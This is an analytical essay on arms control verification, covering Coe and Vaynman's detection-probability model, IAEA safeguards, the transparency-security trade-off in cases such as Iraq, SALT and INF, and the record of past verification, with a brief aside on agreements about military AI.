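In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman turned these considerations into a formula. In their model, state A monitors state B, which might arm. Each period, A either offers B a share of whatever they are disputing or takes costly action against it, such as sanctions, war or a build-up of its own. If B accepts the offer, it secretly decides whether to spend money on arming. If B succeeds in arming, everyone learns of it at once, because B gains by showing its new strength. If B tries and fails, A may notice the attempt, and B can try again next period.

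Under a deal, B refrains from arming and A offers it more than it would otherwise get. If A detects cheating, the generous offers stop and both states go back to behaving as they would have without a deal. Coe and Vaynman show that such a deal can work without inspections if, and only if,

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

where:

- δ, the discount factor, is how much a state values something next period compared with the same thing now;
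- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period;
- τ is the detection probability, the chance that A notices an attempt in that period;
- S is the surplus, which is what A and B together save by avoiding the arming or conflict that would follow without a deal;
- k is what one period's attempt costs B;
- W is what B can expect over all future periods once it has armed;
- V is what B can expect if A catches and punishes it.

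The left side is what B expects to lose from one period of cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. A can reward B's compliance with at most S, because if it offered more, A would do better to leave the deal. B loses the reward if its attempt succeeds, since A then knows what B has done, or if the attempt fails and A notices. The expression in square brackets is the chance that B loses the reward.

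A can't lower V just by threatening harsher punishment. Coe and Vaynman prove that the worst punishment A can credibly threaten is to behave as it would without a deal. Anything harsher would hurt A too, so B would not believe the threat.

Suppose a period is a month, δ = 0.95, λ = 0.05, k = 0.05 and S = 1. The whole dispute is worth 1 a month, or 20 after discounting, so the deal saves a twentieth of its value. If arming would improve B's prospects by 4 (W − V = 4), the right side is −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.14. The left side is 0.0475 + 0.9025τ, so τ must be at least 0.10. The table gives the required monthly detection probability for this gain from arming and two larger ones, and shows how it changes if B can arm twice as fast or the deal saves twice as much.

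| Prize (W − V) | Basic case | Faster arming (λ = 0.10) | More valuable deal (S = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 27% | 2% |
| 8 | 31% | 72% | 13% |
| 12 | 52% | impossible | 24% |

These numbers are invented, and the table holds S and V fixed, although in the full model they depend partly on the other quantities. Still, the table shows how much the required detection probability can vary. A probability that is more than high enough for one agreement may be far too low for another that uses the same satellites. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a state that is proficient in nuclear technology. A deal that limits it to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one that limits it to none, because a few secret bombs change the balance of power much more when the state is supposed to have none.

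If the prize is 2 or less, the required detection probability in the basic case is zero. The treaty on deployed warheads that Bush and Putin signed in 2002 may have been close to this case. It had no verification provisions and didn't define the warheads it limited, so each government declared its own count. According to Woolf, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, told senators that both countries were making reductions they had already decided on, so neither had an interest in evading the treaty.

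### How detection adds up over time

A cheat has to escape notice every month, so a low monthly chance of detection can become a high chance over a year. If the monthly chance is 10 per cent, the cheat's chance of lasting a year is 0.9 to the power of 12, or 28 per cent, so A has a 72 per cent chance of catching it within the year. At 31 per cent a month, that chance rises to almost 99 per cent.

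This calculation assumes that each month's chance of detection is independent of earlier months, which may overstate A's chance of catching B. A site that looks innocent in satellite images in March will probably look innocent in April. Suppose half of B's possible hiding places give A a 20 per cent chance of detection each month and the other half give it no chance at all. The average chance in the first month is still 10 per cent, but A's chance of catching B within a year falls from 72 to 47 per cent. More months of the same surveillance can never raise it above 50 per cent.

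How soon A finds out also matters. The "impossible" entry in the table means that even certain detection at the end of each month would not deter B, because B would have a one-in-ten chance each month of winning a prize of 12 before A knew anything. If A received news every week instead, a detection chance of a little over a quarter each week would be enough. This adds up to only roughly 73 per cent over a month, but it deters B because A often finds out before B has succeeded.

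Coe and Vaynman argue that if monitoring can be as good as A likes and does not affect the military balance, a deal is possible however quickly B could arm and however slowly A would respond. A would respond just as slowly without a deal, so signing leaves it no worse off militarily. But they assume that each period is short, so that B has little chance of success before A learns of the attempt. They also assume that A is as ready to respond under a deal as without one, which would not be true of a state that closed its own production lines to comply.

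### What American officials promised

Official American standards describe the required confidence in words. During the SALT negotiations of the 1970s, officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if the United States had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the danger. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), which refers to testimony on SALT II by Harold Brown, the defence secretary in 1979, officials graded their confidence on a scale from "High" to "Very Low".

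Reagan's officials thought this standard was too weak. They believed that the Soviet Union would break treaty provisions even when it gained no military advantage, and that letting it do so was politically damaging. They adopted a standard of "effective" verification, under which the United States should also be able to detect lesser violations that called for a political response. Woolf observes that the two standards sounded much alike when officials asked the Senate to approve a treaty.

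For example, Paul Nitze, who had proposed the cost test for missile defences, told senators in 1988 that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) gave "not perfect confidence, but high confidence". He said that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force for any length of time without "the very real prospect" that the United States would get "some indication" of it. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, also from the INF debate, contains the better-known formula, which defines the aim as detecting significant violations "in time to respond as necessary". Nitze's standard is weaker, because a prospect of some indication might only be enough to start an inquiry.

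Coe and Vaynman's formula gives the detection probability at which B would rather not cheat, whereas the American standards concern whether the United States would be safe if B cheated anyway. In the basic case with a prize of 4, a 10 per cent monthly chance of detection is just about enough to deter B. But if B did cheat and kept trying, it would have roughly one chance in three of succeeding before A noticed. A government can accept that risk if it is sure it understands B's incentives, but otherwise it will want a higher detection probability. This is probably why American officials preferred to promise time to respond.

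Critics of "adequate" verification doubted that it deterred much cheating. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* (1987) argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant and that monitoring had not prevented them. It cited a new missile, the SS-25, which the Reagan administration considered a breach of SALT II. In *Verification* (1985), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Allan Krass thought that verification did deter significant secret violations. He did not expect it to stop a government from exploiting ambiguous wording or stretching a limit slightly to see how the other side would react.

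These positions are closer than they look, since much of the disagreement is over which violations count as significant. Under the formula, a low chance of detection is enough to deter a small breach, because the prize is small, but only if A is willing to end the deal over it. No government would give up a valuable treaty over one ambiguous missile. B knows this, so it can get away with small breaches even when A sees them clearly.

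Failing to respond to detected cheating weakens deterrence just as failing to detect it does. If A acts on only half of the attempts it detects, it needs to detect 62 per cent of attempts each month to deter cheating as well as it would by detecting 31 per cent and acting on all of them. Woolf recalls that many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected their government to lack either the forces or the will to answer Soviet cheating, and so concluded that the treaties were a bad bargain no matter how closely the United States monitored them. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, calls effective response "probably the weakest aspect" of verification regimes.

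A government can also sign an agreement that it can't verify well. According to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009), an administration that can't verify compliance effectively should say so, but can still pursue the agreement if it serves American interests. The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of doing this, because the US government saw little value in germ weapons but the Soviet government evidently disagreed. The formula assumes that both states know all the quantities in it, but in practice A has to guess what arming would be worth to B.

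### How nuclear inspectors put numbers on it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has gone further than any government in turning these judgements into numbers. Its inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to make weapons. They start from the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material with which the agency can't rule out someone making a bomb. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, which needs further enrichment for use in a bomb, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

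The IAEA also estimates how long it would take to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. The conversion times below come from the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary. The 2001 edition sets timeliness goals for how soon inspectors should detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity. These goals apply to countries where the agency has not ruled out undeclared material.

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
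|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides and other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The more quickly a country could use a material, the sooner inspectors should notice that it is missing, which is the relationship between λ and τ in the formula. Even so, the goals leave little or no time to respond. For the most dangerous materials, a country could finish its bomb parts before the month allowed for detection was up. But the conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that every workshop is ready, that engineers have practised on substitute materials and that the other components already exist, and they leave out transport and final assembly. A less prepared country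 would take longer, giving other governments more time.

For its sampling plans, the agency used two detection probabilities, 90 per cent for "high" and 20 per cent for "low". Detection is much easier when a cheat has to leave traces in many places. Suppose that a store holds 100 sealed containers and a thief has to empty ten to collect a significant quantity. Inspectors who check 20 at random have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty container. For a 20 per cent chance, they need to check only two or three. But if one container holds a significant quantity by itself, they have to check 90 for a 90 per cent chance.

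Even the IAEA does not claim to know how much detection it takes to deter a country. It expects deterrence to rise with its ability to detect cheating but calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". Its numbers depend on physics and on how long engineering takes, not on what a particular government would gain from a bomb or lose if inspectors found it. In recent years the agency has drawn up a separate plan for each country, based on factors such as the country's nuclear industry and the technically possible ways it could acquire material for a bomb, but the agency still avoids judging the country's intentions.

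### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions, but their readings could not always be distinguished from those of earthquakes, so both governments considered letting inspectors visit the site of a suspicious tremor. According to War on the Rocks, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven.

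A simple example shows what the four extra inspections might have bought. Suppose that the instruments leave either 50 or 20 tremors a year unexplained and that five of these are secret tests. Inspectors choose tremors to visit at random, and they always recognise a test site when they reach one. Their chances of finding at least one of the five tests are then:

| | 50 unexplained tremors | 20 unexplained tremors |
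|---|---|---|
| 3 inspections a year | 28% | 60% |
| 7 inspections a year | 55% | 92% |

Seven inspections are better than three, but three with better seismometers beat seven with worse ones. Real inspectors would also do better than the table suggests, because they would visit the most suspicious tremors first. The table doesn't show how high the chance of detection has to be. That depends on what five secret tests would be worth to Moscow and what Moscow would lose if the Americans discovered one, and a seismologist is no better placed than anyone else to judge either. War on the Rocks calls each government's number a "political judgment" about how much uncertainty to accept.

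The dispute over the number of inspections may also have been a proxy for other disagreements. The two governments had not settled how inspectors would work or what the treaty would say, and Soviet leaders had reason to fear that inspectors would spy. The preface to Krass's book warns that arguments about verification often conceal arguments about whether arms control is desirable. An opponent of a test ban could always ask for a few more inspections without saying that he opposed the ban.

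The treaty the two countries signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. It did not ban underground tests, partly because, according to Woolf, the countries could not agree on the number of inspections. Half a century later, under New START, the United States and Russia each accepted up to 18 inspections a year of their missile, bomber and submarine bases, and Ifft notes that both used their full quotas.

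### False alarms

Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms, such as an earthquake mistaken for a bomb test, out of their formula. In their model, A sometimes misses an attempt to arm but never detects one that didn't happen. They say in a footnote that a modest rate of false alarms would not change the character of their results, but that a deal becomes harder to sustain as the rate rises because a state that complies may be punished anyway.

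It is possible to estimate the size of the effect by adding false alarms to the earlier example. Suppose that A punishes every alarm, true or false, by ending the deal, and that the chance of a false one is φ each month. The bracket on the left side becomes λ + τ(1 − λ) − φ, because B now gives up less by cheating: it might have lost the deal even if it had behaved. The surplus S also shrinks, since both sides expect the deal to end sooner. With a prize of 8, the results are:

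| False alarms per month | Surplus from the deal | Required detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 31% |
| 1% | 0.84 | 39% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 71% |

A rate of 5 per cent a month gives a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within a year. With a prize of 12, this rate would make the deal impossible in the example, even if A never missed a real attempt.

More sensitive monitoring doesn't solve the problem, because it usually produces more false alarms as well as more true ones. For example, the accounts of a factory that handles plutonium as powder and liquid never balance exactly, since some plutonium sticks to the pipes and every measurement contains some error. Suppose these errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.7 kilograms, about a third of a significant quantity. Inspectors have to decide how large a shortfall should trigger an alarm.

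| Alarm if the shortfall exceeds | False alarm rate | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 kg | 5% | 91% |
| 6.2 kg | 1% | 75% |
| 8.2 kg | 0.1% | 46% |

The IAEA usually sets the false alarm rate for such tests at 5 per cent or less, to limit the number of discrepancies its inspectors have to investigate. It can tolerate a rate that high because it doesn't treat a discrepancy as proof of diversion. Inspectors first look for an innocent explanation, such as a mistake in the records. A shortfall of a significant quantity or more counts as a possible anomaly, which they have to resolve before they can say they have met their goal for the site.

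In the earlier example, if A investigates each alarm before acting, and clears nine in ten false alarms but never a real one, the rate of wrongful punishment falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent a month. The required detection probability then falls from 71 to about 35 per cent. The on-site inspections under discussion in 1963 were attractive for this reason, since they could show whether a suspicious tremor had been a bomb or an earthquake.

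How a government interprets an alarm also depends on what it believed beforehand. Suppose that A detects 31 per cent of real attempts each month and has a 5 per cent false alarm rate. If A thought there was a 5 per cent chance that B was cheating, an alarm should raise its estimate to about 25 per cent. If it started at 50 per cent, the same alarm should raise its estimate to 86 per cent. Two officials who started with different estimates can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to act on the same alarm.

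Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials relied on an informant code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile germ-weapon laboratories. Iraq had cheated before, so the story seemed plausible. Ifft cites Curveball to show how much trouble a doubtful source can cause when inspectors have to prove that something does not exist. He adds that it took a long time to convince people that Iraq had no Scud missiles left, even though inspectors had unlimited access and Scuds are large.

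## Weighing what inspection reveals against what it assures

On-site inspection can clear up a false alarm and catch cheating that satellites miss. But inspectors who visit a base to count missiles also learn how it is laid out, how well its guards do their job and what else it contains. Even a government that means to comply may have reason to refuse inspection, because information that proves compliance may also help an enemy attack or compete. This problem is called the transparency-security trade-off.

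Coe and Vaynman think this trade-off is the main reason arms control is rare. In their formula for a deal without inspections, state A can only watch state B from outside. In a second version of the model, B can let A's inspectors in. This raises the chance that A notices an attempt to arm, but it may also improve A's prospects if A attacks B or tries to outbuild it. A deal now requires inspections that make detection likely enough for B to prefer complying, but don't reveal so much that A would rather use the information than keep the deal.

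### When no level of inspection will do

In one of the earlier examples, the dispute was worth 20, arming would improve B's prospects by 8, and A needed a 31 per cent chance of detecting an attempt each month. Suppose A can expect 12 and B can expect 7 without a deal, so a deal saves the remaining 1. B can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth about 7.35 to B in the model. The deal has to give B at least that much, so it can give A at most 12.65. If what the inspectors learn raises A's prospects in a conflict from 12 to more than 12.65, A will break the deal.

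The table shows four levels of access, with invented figures for how much each adds to A's prospects in a conflict.

| Access | Monthly chance of detection | A's gain if B has few secrets near the inspected sites | A's gain if B has many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Declared sites | 40% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Any site, with notice | 60% | 0.5 | 2 |
| Any site, at any time | 95% | 1 | 4 |

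Satellites alone don't detect enough. If B has few secrets near the sites, either of the two middle levels will do, because detection is likely enough and A gains less than 0.65. If B has many, even visits to declared sites give A too much, and no level of access works. (Inspections that weaken B also make arming more tempting to it, which raises the required detection probability, but only to about 35 per cent at most.)

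A can't solve this problem by promising not to use what its inspectors learn, because nothing would enforce the promise. B has a reason to keep inspectors out even if it has nothing to hide about the banned weapon, so its refusal is weaker evidence of cheating than it seems.

The size of the trade-off depends on the weapon and on the country. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material for bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Producing the material takes a few large plants that work slowly, while bombs could be made on a small scale at many military bases, disguised as work on conventional explosives. Inspectors checking the second ban would therefore have to see much more of the country's defences. A country with a free press and privately owned factories has less to lose from inspections than one whose army runs the factories and whose government hides the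 state of the economy.

### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. According to the Arms Control Association, the resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq and linked the lifting of sanctions to its disarmament. Inspectors came from the IAEA and a new UN commission, UNSCOM. Iraq destroyed its stocks early and had suspended its programmes by 1996. But it kept obstructing inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons it no longer had.

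Coe and Vaynman argue that the inspections America needed were too dangerous for Saddam Hussein to accept. American intelligence had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the war, so watching from outside was not enough. But the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security service that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether inspectors' requests threatened the regime, and almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites linked to Saddam's security.

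The book chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors* draws on the same archive and reaches a different conclusion. It argues that Saddam withheld full cooperation mainly because he came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. In August 1991 he was already complaining to advisers that he had given up everything and received nothing in return. He also feared that admitting past cheating would bring more punishment, so Iraq generally confessed only to what it thought the inspectors already knew.

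In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, defected and began talking to inspectors. Iraq then packed its remaining weapons documents into boxes, left them at Kamil's chicken farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. The CIA concluded years later that Iraq had genuinely been trying to come clean. At the time, the episode mostly showed foreign governments how much Iraq had hidden. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq complied with its weapons obligations.

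The two explanations fit different years. *Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts that intrusive demands mattered later in the 1990s, especially after 1998, when regime change was open American policy. Before 1995, Iraq was mostly covering up old violations. This weakens Coe and Vaynman's claim that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse any inspection and there would have been no war. If Saddam expected sanctions to continue whatever he did, he had little to gain from inspections even if they exposed nothing else. He readmitted inspectors in 2002, under threat of invasion, and the United States invaded anyway.

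### Britain's bare cupboard

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their large warships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. In 1932 the British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns.

Armies and air forces were harder to watch. A country with conscription could call up trained men quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could probably have coped with this. Allied officers had supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919, and even the French, who tended to be strict with Germany, admitted that the supervision had worked.

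France wanted inspections in any wider agreement, but Britain refused. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. The minister in charge of the navy called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to defend France against German attack, and one fear was that inspectors would show France that Britain couldn't keep the promise. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

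This evidence supports the general idea better than it supports the model. In the model, inspections are dangerous because an enemy may exploit them, but Britain was at least as worried about losing an ally's trust.

In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman also consider whether governments chose to limit offensive weapons and leave defensive ones alone. Negotiators discussed the distinction, but each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive. Coe and Vaynman found little sign in the conference transcripts or in internal British and American papers that the distinction determined what the powers agreed to.

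### Why SALT I did without inspectors

American and Soviet officials recognised the trade-off early. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA concluded that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets, so it recommended limits on inspection. The Soviet Union made a similar point in a 1959 disarmament proposal to the UN. That same year it accepted on-site inspections in Antarctica, where they put none of its military secrets at risk, so it did not oppose inspection on principle.

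In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The United States wanted to inspect both missile sites and space-launch sites, but the Soviet Union refused and the talks failed. Eight years later, SALT I froze the number of missile launchers without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, give more weight to a change in the rockets. In 1962 American intelligence reported that Soviet military and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the end of the decade the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known surface pads. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence could easily tell the two apart.

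Jane Vaynman helped write both explanations, and they are compatible. Satellites can count silos because silos are large, slow to build and fixed in place, but they can't detect how many warheads a missile carries. A limit on warheads would probably have required the United States and the Soviet Union to let each other's inspectors look inside their missiles. Relying on satellites made it easier to agree on limits for launchers, but it also helped leave the number of warheads free to grow.

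Monitoring wasn't the only influence on SALT. Some American officials were seeking an advantage, as Maurer found in the ABM talks. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) notes that other recent scholars also think Washington's aims were far more competitive than the usual story about stability suggests. Nixon also wanted an agreement before the 1972 election. These motives help explain why the United States wanted particular limits, but not how it could accept them without inspections.

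### How the INF Treaty came to include them

The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were smaller than long-range missiles and travelled on mobile launchers, which could move at night and avoid detection by satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of almost any site connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused because it thought inspectors would study weapons the treaty didn't cover.

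American officials then realised they couldn't accept their own proposal. Soviet inspectors with the same rights might have learned about American stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. Even experts who usually favoured arms control worried about Soviet inspectors roaming America's most sensitive factories, and the CIA recommended giving up inspections altogether.

In 1986 the United States began to work on a narrower plan, with intrusive inspections but access to only one missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both governments understood that this might miss some violations. Verification was also easier because the treaty abolished a whole class of missiles. A single one found after the deadline would be a violation, whereas a limit of 100 would have required a full count.

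The Soviet leadership had meanwhile come to see inspections as less dangerous. According to memoirs and Politburo records, it decided that the armed forces opposed them largely to conceal waste and incompetence, and that inspectors might embarrass the generals but would not alter the balance of power. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman 2021) adds that Soviet leaders had once feared that openness would make citizens doubt the system. A government's view of how much secrecy it needs can therefore change without any change in its weapons.

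### What the three studies establish

The INF case is Coe and Vaynman's most persuasive, because the weapons stayed much the same while the inspection plan changed, and an agreement followed. The case also shows that the theory is hard to test. If a leadership that wants a deal decides that inspections are safer than its generals claim, the milder trade-off is partly a result of the politics it is supposed to explain.

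It would count against the theory if two governments signed an agreement with intrusive inspections while both believed the inspections put them in serious danger. It would also count against the theory if they privately agreed that inspections were safe and sufficient, and that a deal would benefit both, but still failed to reach one. A fair test would need a measure of the danger that didn't depend on what officials said while arguing for or against a treaty.

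Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races in their three studies account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. This figure measures how large the races were, not how much of the arming the trade-off caused.

They also reject two rival explanations for why arms control is rare. One is that domestic opponents block agreements. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks have a strong case only because the trade-off rules out inspections good enough to satisfy them. That may be true of some Cold War debates, but it doesn't fit Iraq very well. A former State Department official quoted in *Sanctions with Inspectors* recalled that a hostile Congress would have attacked any drastic loosening of the sanctions. Domestic politics stood in the way of rewarding Iraq for complying, and better inspections wouldn't have changed that.

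The other explanation is that governments refuse limits because they believe in the value of nuclear superiority. Coe and Vaynman answer that such a government should still want superiority as cheaply as possible, so it should prefer a deal that preserves its lead to a race with the same result. This argument is sound if both sides agree on who would win the race and the loser can accept an unequal treaty. Often neither condition holds. James Cameron, a scholar who has written about how beliefs about superiority have influenced American policy, thinks arms control today has to be part of a wider political accommodation. If he is right, a safe method of inspection will not be enough to secure an agreement.

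### When the same technology has civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe come closer to an independent measure because they start from the technology rather than from what negotiators said about it. They ask how easy it is to tell military from civilian uses, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Calling a technology "dual use" doesn't tell us much, because nearly every weapon has a civilian counterpart.

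Military uses are easy to tell apart when they look different, when firms make them differently, when armies deploy them in distinctive ways, and when conversion from civilian use is slow. If they are hard to tell apart, a violation can take place in plain sight and other states need closer access to find it. Wide use makes this access more dangerous. An inspector in a drone factory might learn about the weaknesses of other drones, the country's capacity to build more in wartime, or a valuable commercial design. Combining the two gives these predictions:

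| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects, with few problems in monitoring (long-range missiles since 1970) | Modest prospects: states rely on intelligence or tightly restricted inspections (warships, tanks) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them (nuclear technology) | Worst prospects, which Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" (cyber weapons, drones) |

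To test this, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Because some of these changed over time, the list gave 29 cases. They scored each case on both questions, then used case studies, treaty texts from 1816 to 2010 and records of failed talks to see what had happened and whether problems with monitoring were the reason.

Long-range rockets after 1970 and early space technology were the only cases both easy to tell apart and narrow in use, and both led to agreements. Sixteen others were easy to tell apart but widely used, and many of these also produced agreements, eight of them with no cooperative monitoring. Of the six that were narrow in use but hard to tell apart, early biological, chemical and nuclear technology produced agreements, while early firearms, early rockets and hypersonic vehicles did not. Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles,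 modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970 fell in the dead zone, being both hard to tell apart and widely used. The only agreement there was the Biological Weapons Convention.

Space technology moved from the best group to the worst. Early satellites had few jobs, and American intelligence was confident it could recognise an orbiting bomb. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, saying it wasn't a weapon, but struggled to find a way to prove this. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration said that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections might disclose too much. The talks had other troubles, such as the collapse of détente after the Soviet invasion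 of Afghanistan, but they had stalled before that.

The early stages of a nuclear power programme are just as hard to tell apart from those of a weapons programme, since the same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material. Yet many countries accept IAEA inspectors. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors for industrial espionage. They mentioned no danger to the rest of their defences, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow check that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

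The pattern is suggestive, but the test has weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe knew how each case had turned out when they scored it, and five cases are too few to establish a dead zone with much confidence. They count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because states couldn't verify it. But states signed it anyway, so the theory seems better at predicting whether states can verify an agreement than whether they will sign one.

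Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements on military AI to fail for the same reasons as agreements on cyber weapons. They suggest that rules on behaviour may work better than limits on capabilities, although a state can then respond only after the damage is done. Their prediction that AI agreements will fail goes beyond their test, which left out components such as microprocessors and technologies that only support weapons. It also concerns the difficulty of telling military AI from civilian AI, whereas a cap on training compute would apply to both, so inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. They might still see valuable secrets in the data centres.

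### Ways of showing less

Treaties have narrowed the trade-off mainly by reducing what inspectors need to check. An agreed counting rule replaces a fact that is hard to check with one that is easier. Under the SALT II treaty of 1979, once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several, so nobody had to look inside. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry 20 cruise missiles. For missiles, it counted the actual number of warheads, but the host country could cover each one so that inspectors could count them without seeing their shape.

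Perimeter monitoring keeps inspectors outside the building. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, that had assembled the banned SS-20 missile. The factory still assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. The inspectors watched the exits, measured anything large enough to hold a banned missile, and could X-ray part of a missile inside its container. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a plant in Utah. Watching the exits works only if the banned object has to pass through them, and it doesn't detect production at an undeclared second factory.

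Other agreements have restricted where inspectors may go or how long inspections may continue. The armistice that ended the Korean War confined inspectors to named ports of entry, and the Egypt-Israel peace treaty confined them to particular zones. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended after 13 years.

Managed access lets inspectors into a sensitive place but allows the host to protect what is unrelated to the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party demand a "challenge" inspection of almost any site in another party's territory. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, switch off computers and restrict chemical analysis to substances relevant to the treaty. It may also ask the inspectors to visit only some of the rooms, which the inspectors choose.

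As with the sealed containers in a nuclear store, this last method works best when cheating takes up a lot of space. If inspectors pick ten of a building's 100 rooms at random, they have only a 10 per cent chance of entering any particular room, such as one with an unrelated secret. Their chance of finding banned work is about 67 per cent if it fills ten rooms, but only 10 per cent if it fits into one. No party asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so it is also hard to know how well such inspections would work.

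An international inspectorate could in principle see everything and report only whether a country was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep their other secrets, and the CIA's infiltration of UNSCOM shows why they might not.

An information barrier lets inspectors check a secret object without seeing the measurements. A detector measures the object, such as a container that may hold plutonium from a warhead, and the electronics show only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002 but never put it into use. It would have checked whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount.

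The main difficulty is getting both sides to trust the box. The host fears that it secretly records the measurement, while the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show green. If the inspectors open it afterwards, they may find the secret it was built to protect. One solution is to build several identical units and let the inspectors choose at random which to use on the warhead and which to take home and dismantle. The host keeps the used unit, so the inspectors never examine one that has measured the warhead.

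## How past violations were found and answered

No treaty has yet used an information barrier, so the evidence on whether verification works comes from simpler tools, such as satellites, seismometers, site visits and bookkeeping. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed how these tools had performed in three kinds of nuclear agreement and looked for serious violations they had missed.

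| Type of agreement | Strongest system in wide use | What has tested it | Known major failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the spread of nuclear weapons | IAEA inspections with an Additional Protocol, which gives access beyond declared nuclear sites | Undeclared nuclear work in Iran | None |
| US-Soviet and US-Russian limits | Data exchanges and inspections under the INF Treaty, START I and New START | One banned Russian missile | None |
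| Test bans | A global network of about 300 sensors | Six North Korean tests | None |

Weaker inspection systems were worse at finding violations. Before the Additional Protocols of the late 1990s, IAEA inspectors concentrated on the nuclear sites that countries declared, and they failed to notice secret sites built by Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. The older system did have some successes. In North Korea, for example, the first inspections showed that the government had processed more plutonium than it admitted.

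The strongest systems have faced so few attempts to cheat that their clean record is limited evidence that they catch cheating reliably. A system that catches only 37 per cent of violations would still have a one-in-twenty chance of catching three out of three. Baker calls the Additional Protocols "nearly untested" against secret weapons work. North Korea's nuclear tests were not attempts to evade the test ban, because the country had never signed it.

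Undetected violations are a more basic problem, because they can make a verification system's record look better than it is. If a system catches five of ten attempted violations, the other five count against it only if they become public. If each has a one-in-five chance of becoming public, there is about a one-in-three chance that none will, and the system will appear to have caught five out of five. Uncertainty can also last for years without counting as a failure. For 2021, the IAEA had not yet concluded whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 countries with full safeguards and an Additional Protocol.

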